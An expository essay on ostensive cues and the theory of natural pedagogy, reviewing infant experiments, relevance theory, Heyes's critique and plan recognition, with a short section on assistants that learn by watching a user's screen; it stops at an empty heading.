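# Ostensive cues and how a learner detects that it is being taught

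## What an ostensive cue is and why a learner needs one

An ostensive cue is a signal that marks an act as communication and shows whom it addresses. The standard example is eye contact, and others include calling someone's name and the sing-song voice adults use with babies. Developmental psychologists took the idea from the philosophy of language to explain how infants learn so much from adults before they understand what adults say. Engineers who build software that watches its user at work now face a version of the same question, which is how a learner detects that it is being taught.

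Suppose a woman opens a kind of container that the child across the table has never seen. She squeezes two sides of the lid, gives it a quarter turn and lifts. She is absorbed in the task and never looks up. A minute later she catches the child's eye, says "look", and repeats the same movements. The second demonstration shows nothing about how the container opens that the first did not.

The child may nevertheless conclude more than before. While the woman was absorbed, the child could gather that she wanted this container open and that these movements opened it. The squeeze might have been a habit, or a remedy for one warped lid. Once she has called for attention, the child can reason that she chose what to show, so the squeeze probably matters even though it looks pointless. She would also be unlikely to interrupt someone over a single lid, so the lesson is probably about containers of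 this sort. None of this is certain, because "look" might have been the start of "look, it's empty".

In *Natural pedagogy*, the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely (2009) use the opening of a milk carton to illustrate the induction problem. A learner observes particular objects at one time and in one place, but knowledge is useful only if it carries over to others, so the learner has to decide how far to generalise. Theories of learning usually explain this statistically, with the learner watching many people open many cartons and keeping what recurs. A demonstration is quicker because the demonstrator has already picked out what is worth keeping. Csibra and Gergely grant that this depends heavily on the teacher's cooperation and good will, and a child who generalises from a single demonstration will generalise a mistake just as readily.

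The learner must decide not only how widely the lesson applies but also which parts of the scene belong to it. Learners may take in the whole demonstration and leave parts out when they copy it, or they may attend only to some parts from the start, according to *Social Pre-treatment Modulates Attention Allocation to Transient and Stable Object Properties*, a study of infant attention. Either way, they need some basis for choosing, and what they can see of how an unfamiliar tool works often doesn't provide one.

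### Informing without communicating

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Meaning* (1957) that a person who means something by an act must intend to make an audience believe something and must also intend the audience to recognise that intention. He showed why the first intention is not enough with the example of a man who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. The man intends to produce a belief, but nobody would say that he has told the detective anything, and his plan works only if the detective does not recognise his intention.

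Grice thought even this was too weak. In his example, someone shows a man either a photograph or a drawing of an acquaintance being too familiar with the man's wife. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to inform him rather than as a doodle. Grice counted only the drawing as a case of meaning something, because only there does recognizing the intention help produce the belief.

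Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed this analysis into relevance theory, a theory of communication whose vocabulary infant researchers adopted. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) defines an informative intention as the intention to inform an audience of something, and a communicative intention as the intention to inform the audience of that informative intention. In their example, a guest who quietly leaves his empty glass where the host will notice it has an informative intention but not a communicative one. If he waves the glass at her, he has both. A glass that she happens to notice suggests that he *might* like another drink, while a waved one generally justifies the conclusion that he *would* like one. The second conclusion is stronger because demanding someone's attention raises the expectation of something worth attending to, and the mere possibility that he wants a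 drink would not meet it.

The same in-between case is possible with the container. The woman might slow down and tilt the lid towards the child while pretending to mind her own business. She would then be informing the child without communicating, and her act would no longer be incidental behaviour, which is done for its own ends and not to inform anyone watching. Christophe Heintz and Thom Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Being ostensive*, call this "hidden authorship" and find it common in poker, where players try to influence one another's beliefs without being seen to try. Nobody can have a communicative intention without an informative one because, as Csibra (2010) points out in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, the first is an intention about the second.

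Demonstrating how a lid comes off doesn't fit Grice's own test well, though. It resembles the photograph more than the drawing, because the child would have learned something even if she had seen it by accident. Wilson and Sperber's account allows for such cases. They note that the cue often just adds a layer of intention to information the audience could have picked up anyway. In *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*, Sperber and Wilson (2015) argue more generally that a theory of communication must cover far more than Grice's definition does. Their notion is more useful for a theory of teaching. The child could see for herself that the lid came off, but the call for attention also showed her that the woman wanted her to learn how.

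### "For you" and "about that"

An audience can recognise that somebody is trying to communicate before it knows what they mean. Csibra gives the example of a foreigner who is plainly addressing us in a language we do not speak. Working out what somebody means takes inference, because the evidence nearly always fits several readings. Recognising that they are trying to communicate need not take inference, because an ostensive cue has to convey only that the source has something to make known, and to whom. This is the same on every occasion, so a fixed code can convey it.

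A referential cue, unlike an ostensive one, picks out what the communication is about. Chris Frith's *Social cognition* (2008) describes a typical teaching scene in which a mother makes eye contact with her infant, then looks at an object and points to it, and then names it. The eye contact is ostensive, while the look and the pointing are referential. The mother uses her eyes for both purposes within a second or two, and the uses differ in whether she looks at the infant or at the object.

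Something that merely attracts attention is not an ostensive cue. If the woman drops the lid and it clatters, the child will look up just as fast, but she has no reason to think the clatter was for her benefit. The distinction is easy to state but surprisingly hard to test, because every ostensive cue also attracts attention. Csibra accepts this and treats heightened attention as part of what an ostensive cue does. He argues that there must be more to it, since infants smile at a person who makes eye contact but not at a flash of light. That argument is thin on its own, because eye contact may simply be pleasant. His stronger evidence concerns how infants interpret what comes next, though even there the boundary between ostension and attention is disputed. *Is ostension any more than attention?* (Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues, 2014) reports that six-month-olds followed an adult's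 gaze to an object after she shivered while looking down, which attracts attention but addresses nobody, just as they did after eye contact.

Theorists also disagree about what makes a cue ostensive. Bálint Forgács (2024), in *Meaning as mentalization*, contrasts relevance theory, in which an ostensive act works by capturing attention and so prompting a search for relevance, with Csibra and Gergely's account, in which particular signals have their effect because they are ostensive. Heintz and Scott-Phillips depart furthest from a fixed list of cues, treating ostension as whatever behaviour an informative intention drives. They take up the suggestion that a driver in stationary traffic who turns her front wheels may be telling drivers in the next lane that she wants to move over. If they are right, no list of cues could be complete for adults. Csibra's view allows for this, since he agrees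 that people often infer ostension from context. He claims only that specialised cues offer a quicker way, which matters most to those least able to make the inference.

Experiments on adults give some evidence that instruction is more than a stronger form of observation. Frith describes studies of learned fear by Elizabeth Phelps and her colleagues. Volunteers who watched another person receive a shock whenever a blue square appeared came to fear the square themselves, even when the experimenters masked it so that nobody could report seeing it. Volunteers who had only heard that a shock would follow the square did not react to it when it was masked. Frith concludes that instruction, unlike observation, depends on recognizing that a signal is a signal. But the instruction in these experiments was verbal, and words differ from a shown action in many ways, so the result applies to the container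 example only by analogy.

### The cues proposed for infants

Most of the speech an infant hears is meant for somebody else, and an infant cannot tell from the content which speech is meant for her, as an adult usually can. Csibra therefore looks for cues that work without any understanding of content. He proposes that a cue counts as innate only if it singles out the infant as the addressee, newborns can distinguish it from other stimuli, and it makes them turn towards its source. He identifies three cues that meet these criteria.

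Eye contact is the clearest ostensive cue, since only the person being looked at can detect it. Csibra and colleagues showed three-day-old babies two photographs of a face, one looking straight at them and one looking away, and no baby turned more towards the averted gaze. The preference disappears when the faces are upside down, which suggests that newborns respond to a face positioned as if to engage them, and not just to a pair of eyes. The preference alone doesn't show what newborns take eye contact to mean. Csibra notes that an animal for which a stare is a threat would also benefit from noticing one, so he bases his argument on the further finding that slightly older infants visibly enjoy eye contact.

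Infant-directed speech is the higher, slower and more melodic speech that adults often use with babies. Csibra thinks its immediate function is simply to show the baby that the utterance is for the baby, while other researchers hold that it catches attention, regulates mood or helps with learning language. Csibra points out that people use similar intonation with foreigners and dogs, who also cannot tell from the words that someone is talking to them, and that parents stop using it as the child masters the language. He adds that when a four-month-old doesn't respond to its mother's opening remark, she raises her pitch on the next attempt, though this fits the attention-catching view equally well.

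Contingent responsiveness means reacting promptly to what the other does, as people do when they take turns in conversation. Csibra gives the example of a prisoner in solitary confinement who hears knocking in the wall. To find out whether it is a message or mice, the prisoner knocks back and listens for whether the noise stops and then resumes. Infants seem to care about contingency very early. In an experiment by Murray and Trevarthen, babies of 6 to 12 weeks watched their mothers over a live video link and then in a replay of the mothers' earlier behaviour. In the replay, the mothers smiled and talked as before but no longer in response to the babies, who looked at them less, smiled less and frowned more. Infants also react to objects that respond to them. John Watson found that two-month-olds smiled and cooed at a mobile that they could move by kicking. Csibra counts this as sensitivity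 to an ostensive cue, whatever its source, though it could equally be pleasure in being in control.

The infant's own name becomes an ostensive cue later, through learning. Parents tend to say it while making eye contact, in infant-directed speech and during play, so it comes to have the same effect as the other cues. Infants recognise their name at around four and a half months and turn their heads to it from about six months. Csibra doubts that the name refers to anything for them at that age and suggests that it works only as a call.

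Because preverbal infants cannot report what they have concluded, researchers infer it from behaviour. They measure how long an infant looks at a scene, assuming that longer looking means the infant has noticed a change or seen something unexpected. They also use eye trackers to record where an infant looks. Senju and Csibra, for example, filmed an actor turning towards one of two objects and checked whether six-month-olds looked at the same one. In search tasks, an adult hides a toy several times in one place and then in another, and the experimenter notes where the infant reaches. In imitation tasks, an adult does something in an odd way, such as switching on a light with her forehead, and the experimenter notes whether the child later copies the method or turns on the light another way. The philosopher Pierre Jacob describes well-known versions of the search and imitation tasks in *The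 scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)*. To test the effect of ostension, experimenters run a task with and without an ostensive cue and compare the results. The comparison depends on a good control, because a cue could produce a difference just by making the infant more alert.

### Keyhole and intended recognition

Computer scientists draw the same distinction based on what an observer can assume. Plan recognition is the task of working out an agent's goal, and the steps towards it, from the actions observed so far. In *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, Henry Kautz (1991) divides it into two cases, using terms he credits to Cohen, Perrault and Allen. In intended recognition, the observer can assume that the agent is deliberately arranging its actions to make its intentions clear. In keyhole recognition, the observer cannot assume this, as when watching someone through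 a keyhole.

An example from Kautz shows why it matters whether an agent wants to be understood. Someone fetches a gun and goes to a bank. The person may be planning a robbery, or may be going hunting and need to cash a cheque on the way. Kautz's method picks the explanation with the fewest separate plans, which is robbery. That is a reasonable guess for a keyhole observer, who watches an agent that isn't trying to be understood. But an agent who wanted to be understood would have foreseen the misreading and done something to prevent it, so an observer of such an agent can also draw conclusions from what the agent left out.

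*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, found that the vast majority of plan-recognition methods address the keyhole case, assuming that the agent is unaware of its observer. But awareness may not be the right way to separate keyhole from intended recognition. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) extends keyhole recognition to agents that know about the observer but don't care, and uses a separate category, obstructed recognition, for agents that know and actively interfere. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) instead emphasizes purpose, describing intended recognition as the case where the agent acts so that others will understand.

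Purpose is a better criterion for teaching than awareness of being watched. Suppose an assistant shares a screen with its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, and sees her rename several files, changing "scan0412.pdf", for example, to "2026-04-12_Harris_invoice.pdf". She knows the assistant can see the screen whether or not she means to teach it anything. If she is just tidying up, the assistant learns that these files have new names and that she perhaps likes to sort by date. It doesn't learn whether she wants dates first in every folder or only in this one because her accountant insists. If she says "watch how I name these", the assistant has reason to treat the date, the order and even the underscores as parts of a rule, and to apply that rule to files it has not seen yet. Mistaking tidying for teaching could lead the assistant to rename a folder that other people's documents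 link to. If it fails to notice that she is teaching, she will have to explain the rule again. An ostensive cue also has to identify whom it addresses, because if a colleague is on the same call, "watch" may not be meant for the assistant.

Much current software learns about users by observing them when they aren't trying to show it anything. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, 2025) presents a system that turns screenshots of ordinary computer use into statements about the user's knowledge, beliefs and preferences, each with a confidence level. *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that spots repetitive edits in screen recordings and suggests a quicker way, which is very close to the file-renaming case. Learning this way also raises the induction problem. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that builds up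 a memory of one user's behaviour. The prompt for its final step requires the model to infer across many remembered situations and not to mistake a recurring task for a preference, which is the statistical answer again. *SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) still describes modelling a user's intent from raw screen activity as an open challenge.

Other products ask the user to teach on purpose. *Record and Replay* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, reports that since June 2026 OpenAI's Codex desktop app has let a user perform a task once while the agent watches and turns it into a reusable skill. A system from Salesforce's research group also learns a workflow from one recorded demonstration. Starting the recording serves the same purpose as eye contact or saying "look". It marks what follows as a demonstration and makes clear whom it is for, so the software doesn't have to detect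 that it is being taught. But this doesn't help when a user decides partway through her own work that the assistant should learn the task, and says so without starting a recording.

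## The theory of natural pedagogy and its rivals

Natural pedagogy is the theory that human infants are ready by nature to respond to cues such as "look", which work only on a child who is ready for them. Csibra and Gergely argue that human communication, and infants' receptivity to it, are adapted to pass on general knowledge. They accept that people also communicate to coordinate their work, to gossip and to manipulate one another. But they think a creature equipped only to exchange news about the here and now would lack what it needs to learn from others about whole kinds of things.

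Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies children and apes, instead traces communication to a motive to cooperate. He argues that partners in a joint task need to keep each other informed. For example, one hunter may need to tell another that the deer went left. Natural pedagogy would make an infant readier to learn about deer in general than about where one deer went.

### Three claims about infants

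Csibra and Gergely first claim that infants are sensitive from birth to signals that somebody is addressing them. If so, newborns, who have had almost no time to learn, should turn towards eye contact, infant-directed speech and things that respond to them. The claim would be weaker if these preferences emerged only after months of experience with adults, or if newborns were responding to some simpler feature unrelated to being addressed.

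They also claim that an infant whom an adult has addressed expects the message to be about something and searches for it where the adult looks or points. She should therefore follow a turn of the adult's head if the adult greeted her first, and mostly ignore the same turn otherwise. This prediction fails if infants follow the turn just as readily after anything that makes them watch the adult. In *György Gergely replies to Marion Vorms and Olivier Morin*, Gergely also uses "referential" more loosely, for the promise of some content that comes with any ostensive act. Eye-tracking data could not refute that looser claim, so the gaze experiments bear only on the narrower one.

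The theory differs most from its rivals in proposing a genericity bias, a tendency to take communicated information as true of a kind of thing, not only of the case at hand. This leads to an unusually risky prediction. An object's shape helps in recognising others of its kind, while its location usually doesn't. So an infant who is shown an object by an adult should remember its shape better, and its location *worse*, than if she had merely seen it. The bias would lose support if infants addressed by adults remembered more about everything, or if infants who weren't addressed generalised just as far.

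### Why evolution might have favoured pupils

A child can learn an action by watching when its purpose is visible, as when someone cracks a nut with a stone. Csibra and Gergely suspect that watching stopped being enough when our ancestors began using tools to make other tools. When someone strikes flakes off one stone to get an edge for shaping another, the useful result is still several steps away, and an onlooker can't tell which strokes matter or whether an odd grip is just a habit. Csibra and Gergely call such skills cognitively opaque. A learner who copies only what makes sense to her will leave out essential steps, but if she copies everything, she will copy the habits too.

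An expert can solve this problem by showing the novice only the steps that matter. Ostensive signals help the novice tell the demonstration apart from ordinary work, but she still has to accept steps that she cannot check. She therefore relies on the teacher's good will, which Csibra and Gergely call "epistemic benevolence". The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, the theory's most thorough critic, counts this reliance among the theory's best ideas in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy* (2016). Many researchers look for the origins of human culture in sophisticated abilities such as language and mindreading, and she credits Csibra and Gergely with seeing that blind trust matters at least as much. Such trust is presumably safest between parents and children, whose interests largely coincide.

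In *Social learning and social cognition* (2006), their first full statement of the theory, Csibra and Gergely proposed that this kind of teaching requires neither language nor an advanced understanding of other minds, and may have helped both to develop. In *Natural pedagogy as evolutionary adaptation* (2011), they gave three arguments for treating it as an adaptation. They knew of no other species that learns socially by communication, they held that every human culture does so, and they thought early stone tools were easier to explain if pedagogy was selected for directly than if it was a by-product of something else, such as language.

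The evolutionary part of the theory is hard to refute. Csibra and Gergely say that finding a similar adaptation in another species would not count against it, because the same adaptation can evolve twice, and stone tools cannot show how an infant a million years ago reacted to eye contact. In *Pedagogy week starts today*, which opened a blog debate about the theory, Olivier Morin (2010) notes that Csibra and Gergely regard the evolutionary story as speculation that others can reject while accepting the claims about infants.

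### Reflexes or inferences

What the theory implies about the infant's mind is less clear. Heyes points out that Csibra and Gergely at first described many of the mechanisms as "low-level" and wrote of cues that trigger imitation. Yet they also wrote that newborns look for potential teachers, which suggests that a newborn has the concept of a teacher. Critics have therefore raised opposite objections. Nakao and Andrews found the theory too reliant on automatic processes, while Beisert and colleagues thought it credited infants with reasoning they aren't capable of.

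Heyes resolves the ambiguity by treating the theory's mental vocabulary as shorthand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it were a rational agent without claiming anything about what goes on inside it. On this reading, Csibra and Gergely could still be right about the function of a baby's response to a sing-song voice even if the response is little more than a reflex.

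Csibra himself claims more than that. On his view, an infant who decodes the signal registers that this person has something to convey to her, then infers what it is from whatever the adult does next. She doesn't have to represent the adult's communicative intention in full, which by Jacob's count takes four levels of thoughts about thoughts and would be very demanding for a six-month-old. Csibra nevertheless maintains that infants have a concept of communicative intention, though at first they can apply it only to messages meant for them.

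He concedes that no experiment had yet shown this. An infant might instead treat eye contact as a reliable sign that something informative is coming, without attributing an intention to anyone. Later work in this tradition puts more weight on inference. *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants* (2018) presents communication as essentially inferential and argues that humans have specialised mechanisms for it.

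Most of the experiments cannot show whether infants respond to the cue itself or to the intention behind it, because they compare infants whom an adult addresses with infants whom nobody addresses, and both readings predict a difference. A better test would separate the two. Suppose an adult smiles and greets an infant, who then discovers that the greeting was for a baby behind her. She should still expect to learn something if the greeting triggers that expectation automatically, but she should stop expecting it if she takes the greeting as a sign of what the adult intends.

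### Attention, reward and bonding

The simplest rival is the attention account, which holds that ostensive cues work by raising attention. It predicts that a noise or movement that is interesting enough will have the same effects as eye contact. The account has trouble explaining the trade-off that the genericity bias predicts. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra reported that when an adult had communicated about an object, nine-month-olds noticed a change in the object but missed a change in its location. The infants showed the opposite pattern when the adult had only reached for it. More attention should have improved memory for both. Defenders of the attention account would have to say that the two gestures drew attention to different things, or that the finding does not hold up.

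Some psychologists suggest that infants simply find eye contact and friendly voices rewarding. Csibra replies that this doesn't explain why they are rewarding, since these cues neither feed nor protect the baby, and newborns like them before they could have learned to associate them with milk. He proposes that infants find them rewarding because they signal that information is coming. Others suggest that the cues serve to bond infants to their parents. Csibra objects that infants respond just as readily to strangers, and even to a mobile that moves when they kick.

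That last objection also applies to natural pedagogy. A mobile is neither a teacher nor a parent, so an infant who coos at one is not responding only to sources of knowledge. A response that evolved for bonding also need not be confined to parents, if for most of our history the people who smiled at a baby were usually the people who looked after it. The explanations are also compatible. A baby might enjoy eye contact because it strengthens bonds and then, being alert and happy, learn more from the person providing it.

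### Are the cues inborn, and are they for teaching?

Heyes divides the theory into five components: eye contact, contingency, infant-directed speech, gaze following and the selective copying of odd actions. For each, she asks whether the effect is real, whether it is a genetic adaptation, and whether the adaptation is specifically for teaching. She concludes that none of the five meets all three conditions.

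Newborns prefer a photograph of a face looking at them to one of a face looking away, but Heyes objects that the photographs differed in another respect. In a face that looks straight ahead, the dark patches of the irises are larger, and the whole picture looks more like the arrangement of two blobs above a third that newborns are known to like. Newborns may therefore have an inborn preference for faces but not for eye contact as such. They also don't show the preference for direct gaze when the head is turned at an angle, and many four-month-olds in a study by Vecera and Johnson looked longer at the averted gaze.

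Csibra has a partial answer. Newborns prefer an upright face pattern to an upside-down one, but Farroni and colleagues found that this preference vanished when the pattern had light features on a dark background, as in a photographic negative. It returned when they put dark spots inside the light "eyes". Newborns therefore seem to prefer something that looks like an iris against the white of an eye, which is more specific than a triangle of blobs. But the experiment compared upright and inverted faces, not faces looking at the baby and faces looking away, so it supports a preference for eyes more than a preference for being looked at.

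Even if infants were proven to prefer eye contact, that preference would not necessarily serve teaching. Heyes notes that young gibbons and rhesus monkeys seem to share it, and that in humans it might serve to elicit care or give the developing brain practice with faces. Csibra responds that the same signal can mean different things to different species. The few infant chimpanzees studied also preferred a direct gaze, but they were at least ten weeks old, and their preference held even when the head was turned.

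Contingent responsiveness does better on the first two tests. Newborns will repeat an action that produces a short, emotionally neutral speech sound, so they apparently enjoy having an effect even when it is worth nothing to them. Csibra also notes that human babies pause while sucking even when they are neither tired nor full, and that mothers tend to jiggle them during the pauses. The baby starts again once the jiggling stops, so the two take turns, much as people do in conversation. Masataka found that two-week-olds paused more often when nobody responded to their pauses, and Csibra suggests that they were checking whether anyone was there to respond.

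Infants' preference for contingency may serve bonding rather than learning from teachers. Csibra and Gergely had argued that bonding was unlikely to be its function, because birds form close attachments without any such preference. Heyes replies with later experiments on newly hatched bobwhite quail. The chicks were more likely to approach a maternal call if it had sounded in response to their own distress calls. Such experience even overcame their usual preference for their own species' call over that of Japanese quail. These results refute the argument from birds and make bonding the more economical explanation, although they don't show that human infants have no further use for contingency.

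Infant-directed speech also passes Heyes's first two tests. Cooper and Aslin found that two-day-olds paid more attention to it than to ordinary speech, and Masataka found the same preference in babies whose parents had been deaf from birth and could not have accustomed them to it. This inborn preference evidently doesn't override what a baby has already learned, since newborns prefer their own mother's ordinary speech to her infant-directed speech, probably because they heard her ordinary speech in the womb.

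The disagreement is about what babies like in infant-directed speech. Earlier studies had mostly compared it with neutral speech between adults, but Trainor and colleagues compared it with emotional speech between adults and found that only its higher pitch set it apart. Its melody and rhythm were similar to those of the emotional adult speech. Babies may be responsible for the higher pitch, since Smith and Trainor showed that mothers raise their pitch further when four-month-olds respond to it with happier behaviour. Heyes concludes that infants just like high-pitched speech, perhaps because they hear high frequencies best. This makes the theory of natural pedagogy less compelling but doesn't contradict it, because if adults seldom speak to one another at that pitch, a baby could tell from pitch alone that the speech is for her.

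The evidence on gaze following and selective copying comes mainly from older infants, who have had time to learn. Heyes accepts that infants follow gaze from about four months but sees no convincing evidence that they do so only when addressed. She also doubts that selective copying is a reliable effect.

Her third test is severe. Evolution often puts old traits to new uses, and a preference that began as a way of bonding might later have been adapted to help infants learn from teachers. Finding the same preference in quail or monkeys shows that it is old, but doesn't rule out a later adaptation in humans. Still, Csibra and Gergely need evidence for the special adaptation for teaching that they claim, and the newborn studies show only that babies are born with some useful preferences.

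### Learning to be taught

Heyes thinks that infants start with general tendencies to bond with people and attend to them, and that ordinary learning makes these tendencies useful for being taught. She calls this cultural pedagogy. In her example, an infant who looks where adults look will sometimes see something interesting. If this happens more often after an adult has made eye contact, the infant will come to follow gaze more readily after eye contact. This learning requires no inborn rule connecting the two, and the adults need not be trying to teach.

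Learning can produce this sort of readiness in older children. In experiments from the 1960s onwards, psychologists praised children for copying some of a set of unfamiliar actions, and the children began to copy the unpraised actions more too. Heyes takes this as a reason to doubt that the urge to copy even pointless actions is inborn. But the children ranged from preschool age to fourteen, so the experiments cannot show how a ten-month-old acquired her habits. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, extend the argument from pupils to teachers. They propose that children inherit a "genetic starter kit" for social learning in general and learn to teach by taking part in teaching. They predict that a child who had never encountered teaching would teach no better than other animals do.

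Csibra and Heyes disagree less than their slogans suggest. Csibra describes the inborn part of the system as very crude, responding to two dark blobs near the top of something, slow and high-pitched speech, and a wide range of contingencies. He thinks infants spend their first months adjusting these preferences to the people around them. Heyes accepts that at least two of the preferences are inborn. The two still disagree about whether infants must also learn to look for a referent and generalise after an ostensive cue. If they must, as Heyes argues, infants whom adults seldom address face to face should be slower to do either.

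### Relevance without a bias

Sperber, one of the founders of relevance theory, accepts much of the infant evidence but sees no need for a genericity bias. He explained why in the comments on Gergely's post *György Gergely on genericity*. A tourist leaving her hotel sees some clouds and thinks nothing of them. If a local man points at them, she will conclude that it may rain, because he must have had some reason to think them worth her attention. Ostension always prompts this kind of inference. Children know almost nothing, so general information is usually the most relevant thing an adult could offer them, and they assume that is what the adult means to convey. Sperber argues that this explanation is simpler, so defenders of the bias need to produce evidence for it.

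Davie Yoon, who had run some of the infant experiments, asked whether the two views differed at all. She imagined one planet whose inhabitants have Sperber's appetite for useful information and another whose inhabitants have the genericity bias, and wondered how a visitor could tell them apart. Sperber answered that the second planet should have more misunderstandings, because its inhabitants would keep mistaking remarks about particular things for general lessons. He added that a bias with that effect is unlikely to have evolved.

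Gergely thought that existing evidence could already distinguish natural pedagogy from the rival view that infants generalise because they want general knowledge. If that view were right, he asked, why don't infants also generalise from what they see when nobody is addressing them? He cited an experiment in which Futó and colleagues showed ten-month-olds two unfamiliar gadgets that came out from behind a screen one at a time. Pulling a handle on one made lights come on, and turning a knob on the other played music. Infants who had first been greeted by a woman's voice looked longer when the screen was removed to reveal only one object, which suggests that they expected two. Infants who had heard an artificial sound instead showed no such expectation. Gergely inferred that only the greeted infants took each function as the mark of a different kind of object.

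Sperber replied that generalising from a single observation is risky, so sensible learners do it selectively. Someone who sees an unfamiliar animal hop may conclude that the species hops, but wouldn't conclude from seeing one limp that the species limps. When a person deliberately displays something, the learner has reason to think it is worth generalising from. Relevance theory therefore also predicts more generalisation after a greeting, so the gadget experiment doesn't decide between the two views.

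Deciding between them requires a situation in which the general reading is clearly *not* the relevant one. Gergely offered a study of adults by Marno and colleagues as an example. Participants had to spot any change in the features or position of objects in an array. If a woman made eye contact with them before pointing at an object, they became worse at noticing that it had moved and better at noticing that it looked different. Position mattered to the task, so it is hard to see how a search for relevance would lead them to neglect it. Even this doesn't establish an inborn bias, because adults may have learned from a lifetime of conversation that people who point usually want to tell them what something is.

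### Is the genericity bias too vague to test?

The philosopher Marion Vorms objected that the theory doesn't make clear what infants are supposed to generalise. Her example was the A-not-B error, in which ten-month-olds keep reaching for a toy's old hiding place after watching it go into a new one. They do so more often when the adult addresses them, and Csibra, Gergely and their colleagues proposed that they mistake the game for a lesson. In *Natural pedagogy and A-not-B tasks*, Vorms asks what the lesson would be. The infants might learn that such toys belong in that container, that the container is for storing things, or that this is how one hides a toy. The last possibility is especially puzzling because the infant's task is to search, not to hide. Defenders of the theory can still claim that the bias produced the error, whichever lesson it is. Vorms developed the criticism in a journal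 article, *A-not-B errors* (2012).

Morin objected to the word "bias". In *Is human communication biased?* he observes that nobody thinks infants treat every message as general, so the theory ought to specify when they do, and it doesn't. If infants favoured general readings over equally plausible particular ones, they would make absurd mistakes. A child who heard that there is bread on the table today would expect it there every day. If they choose the general reading only when it is the most plausible one, they are merely understanding what people mean. He later compared the theory to the claim that human vision is biased towards blue. People do sometimes see blue where there is none, but this would show a bias only if they mistook red for blue more often than blue for red.

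Gergely replied that the vagueness is "not a weakness" of the theory. The bias pushes infants towards the widest generalisation that fits the evidence, and context determines how wide that is. Suppose a mother sees her baby approaching a hot stove, catches the baby's eye and looks at the stove in exaggerated fear. The baby has often seen her mother use the stove, so she should conclude that stoves are dangerous for children rather than for everyone. This is still a general lesson, whereas a baby without the bias might conclude only that her mother is afraid of this stove.

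In *György Gergely on the A-not-B task*, Gergely treats what infants generalise in the search task as a question for experiment, and cites a 1978 study by Shubert and colleagues. When the toy stayed the same throughout, 11 of 12 infants made the error on the first search after the hiding place changed. When the experimenters also switched to a different toy, only 4 of 12 did. The infants had evidently learned something about the toy and not just a hand movement. The result fits Gergely's account, but a new toy might also break a habit of reaching or make the infants look more carefully, and neither explanation involves teaching.

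His reply leaves the bias partly testable. Whatever the exact lesson, infants should generalise further when someone addresses them than when they see the same thing without being addressed, and experimenters can check that. They can also check Morin's point about errors if the task allows errors in both directions. The A-not-B task doesn't, because it can show that infants generalise too much but not that they generalise too little.

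The theory is hard to refute because, when infants don't generalise, a defender can always find something in the context that discouraged them. Gergely's adult example already casts doubt on this defence, because the participants neglected position even though the instructions made it relevant. If context limits the bias, it should have done so there. Researchers could limit such after-the-fact explanations by specifying in advance what the infants know and how it should narrow their conclusions. In an experiment based on the stove example, some infants would first watch adults handle a strange object safely, while others would see it for the first time. An adult would then look at each infant and recoil from the object. Only the infants new to the object should be surprised when another adult picks it up. If both groups reacted alike, Gergely would be wrong about how context limits the bias.

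## Eye-tracking tests of whether infants follow gaze only when addressed

One claim of natural pedagogy is that infants look for what an adult is referring to only if the adult has addressed them. Psychologists have tested this claim quite directly, because it is easier to record where an infant looks than to find out how far she generalises. Most of these tests are based on one experiment, reported in Senju and Csibra's *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals* (2008). Six-month-olds watched short films of a woman sitting at a table with a toy on either side of her. She looks down for two seconds, something draws the infant's attention to her head, and then she turns to one of the toys and looks at it for five seconds.

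Only the middle part of the film differed between groups. Ten infants saw the woman look up into the camera and raise her eyebrows. Another ten saw her stay still while a colourful moving cartoon covered her head. The cartoon was meant to draw their gaze to the same place without anyone addressing them. It seems to have worked, since they watched it for an average of 1.54 seconds per film, similar to the average of 1.61 seconds that the other group spent watching the woman's face while she made eye contact.

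### Scoring a look

The main measure was the infant's first shift of gaze from the woman's head to a toy after her head began to turn. A shift to the toy she chose counts as a match, and a shift to the other toy counts as a mismatch. An infant's difference score is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by their total. Each infant saw six films but often looked at neither toy. An infant who shifted gaze to a toy in four films, with three matches and one mismatch, would score (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1, and random looking averages zero.

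A single infant's score means little, because an infant who picked toys at random would get at least three out of four right nearly a third of the time. Senju and Csibra therefore tested whether each group's average differed from zero, and found that it did after eye contact but not after the cartoon. The two groups also differed from each other. This result is more important, because one average can differ significantly from zero and another not, even when the two are almost the same. However, with only ten infants in the cartoon group, Senju and Csibra could easily have missed a weak tendency to follow gaze.

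Eye contact differs from a cartoon in more than whether it addresses the infant. For example, the woman's face moves and her eyes are visible. To remove these differences, Senju and Csibra ran a second experiment in which all 20 new infants saw the cartoon film and heard a woman say "Hello". Half heard the greeting in infant-directed speech and half in a flat adult tone, from the same speaker and at the same length and volume. Only the infants who heard infant-directed speech followed the woman's gaze, and the groups again differed. The pictures were identical, so they cannot explain the difference. The lively greeting may still have worked by making the infants more alert, rather than by signalling that they were being addressed.

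### A woman who shivers

Szufnarowska and colleagues doubted that a cartoon was a fair comparison. It could have drawn infants' attention away from the woman, and its sudden disappearance could have confused them. They wanted the woman herself to attract the infants' attention, so they had her shiver.

Szufnarowska and colleagues showed 22 six-month-olds films with five different openings. The actor looked up at the infant, shivered while looking down, nodded while looking down, looked up and then nodded, or just kept looking down. Five different women performed the openings, and each infant saw every opening four times. The infants followed gaze after direct gaze and after shivering, but not when there was no cue. Gaze following in the two nodding conditions fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers concluded that "one of the central pillars of natural pedagogy is false".

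Their statistical tests were one-tailed. They checked only for scores above zero, which makes an effect in the expected direction easier to find. The usual two-tailed test doubles the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance. This raises the p-value for shivering from 0.027 to 0.054, just over the conventional limit of 0.05, and the p-value for direct gaze from 0.022 to 0.044, which is still under the limit.

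### The reply

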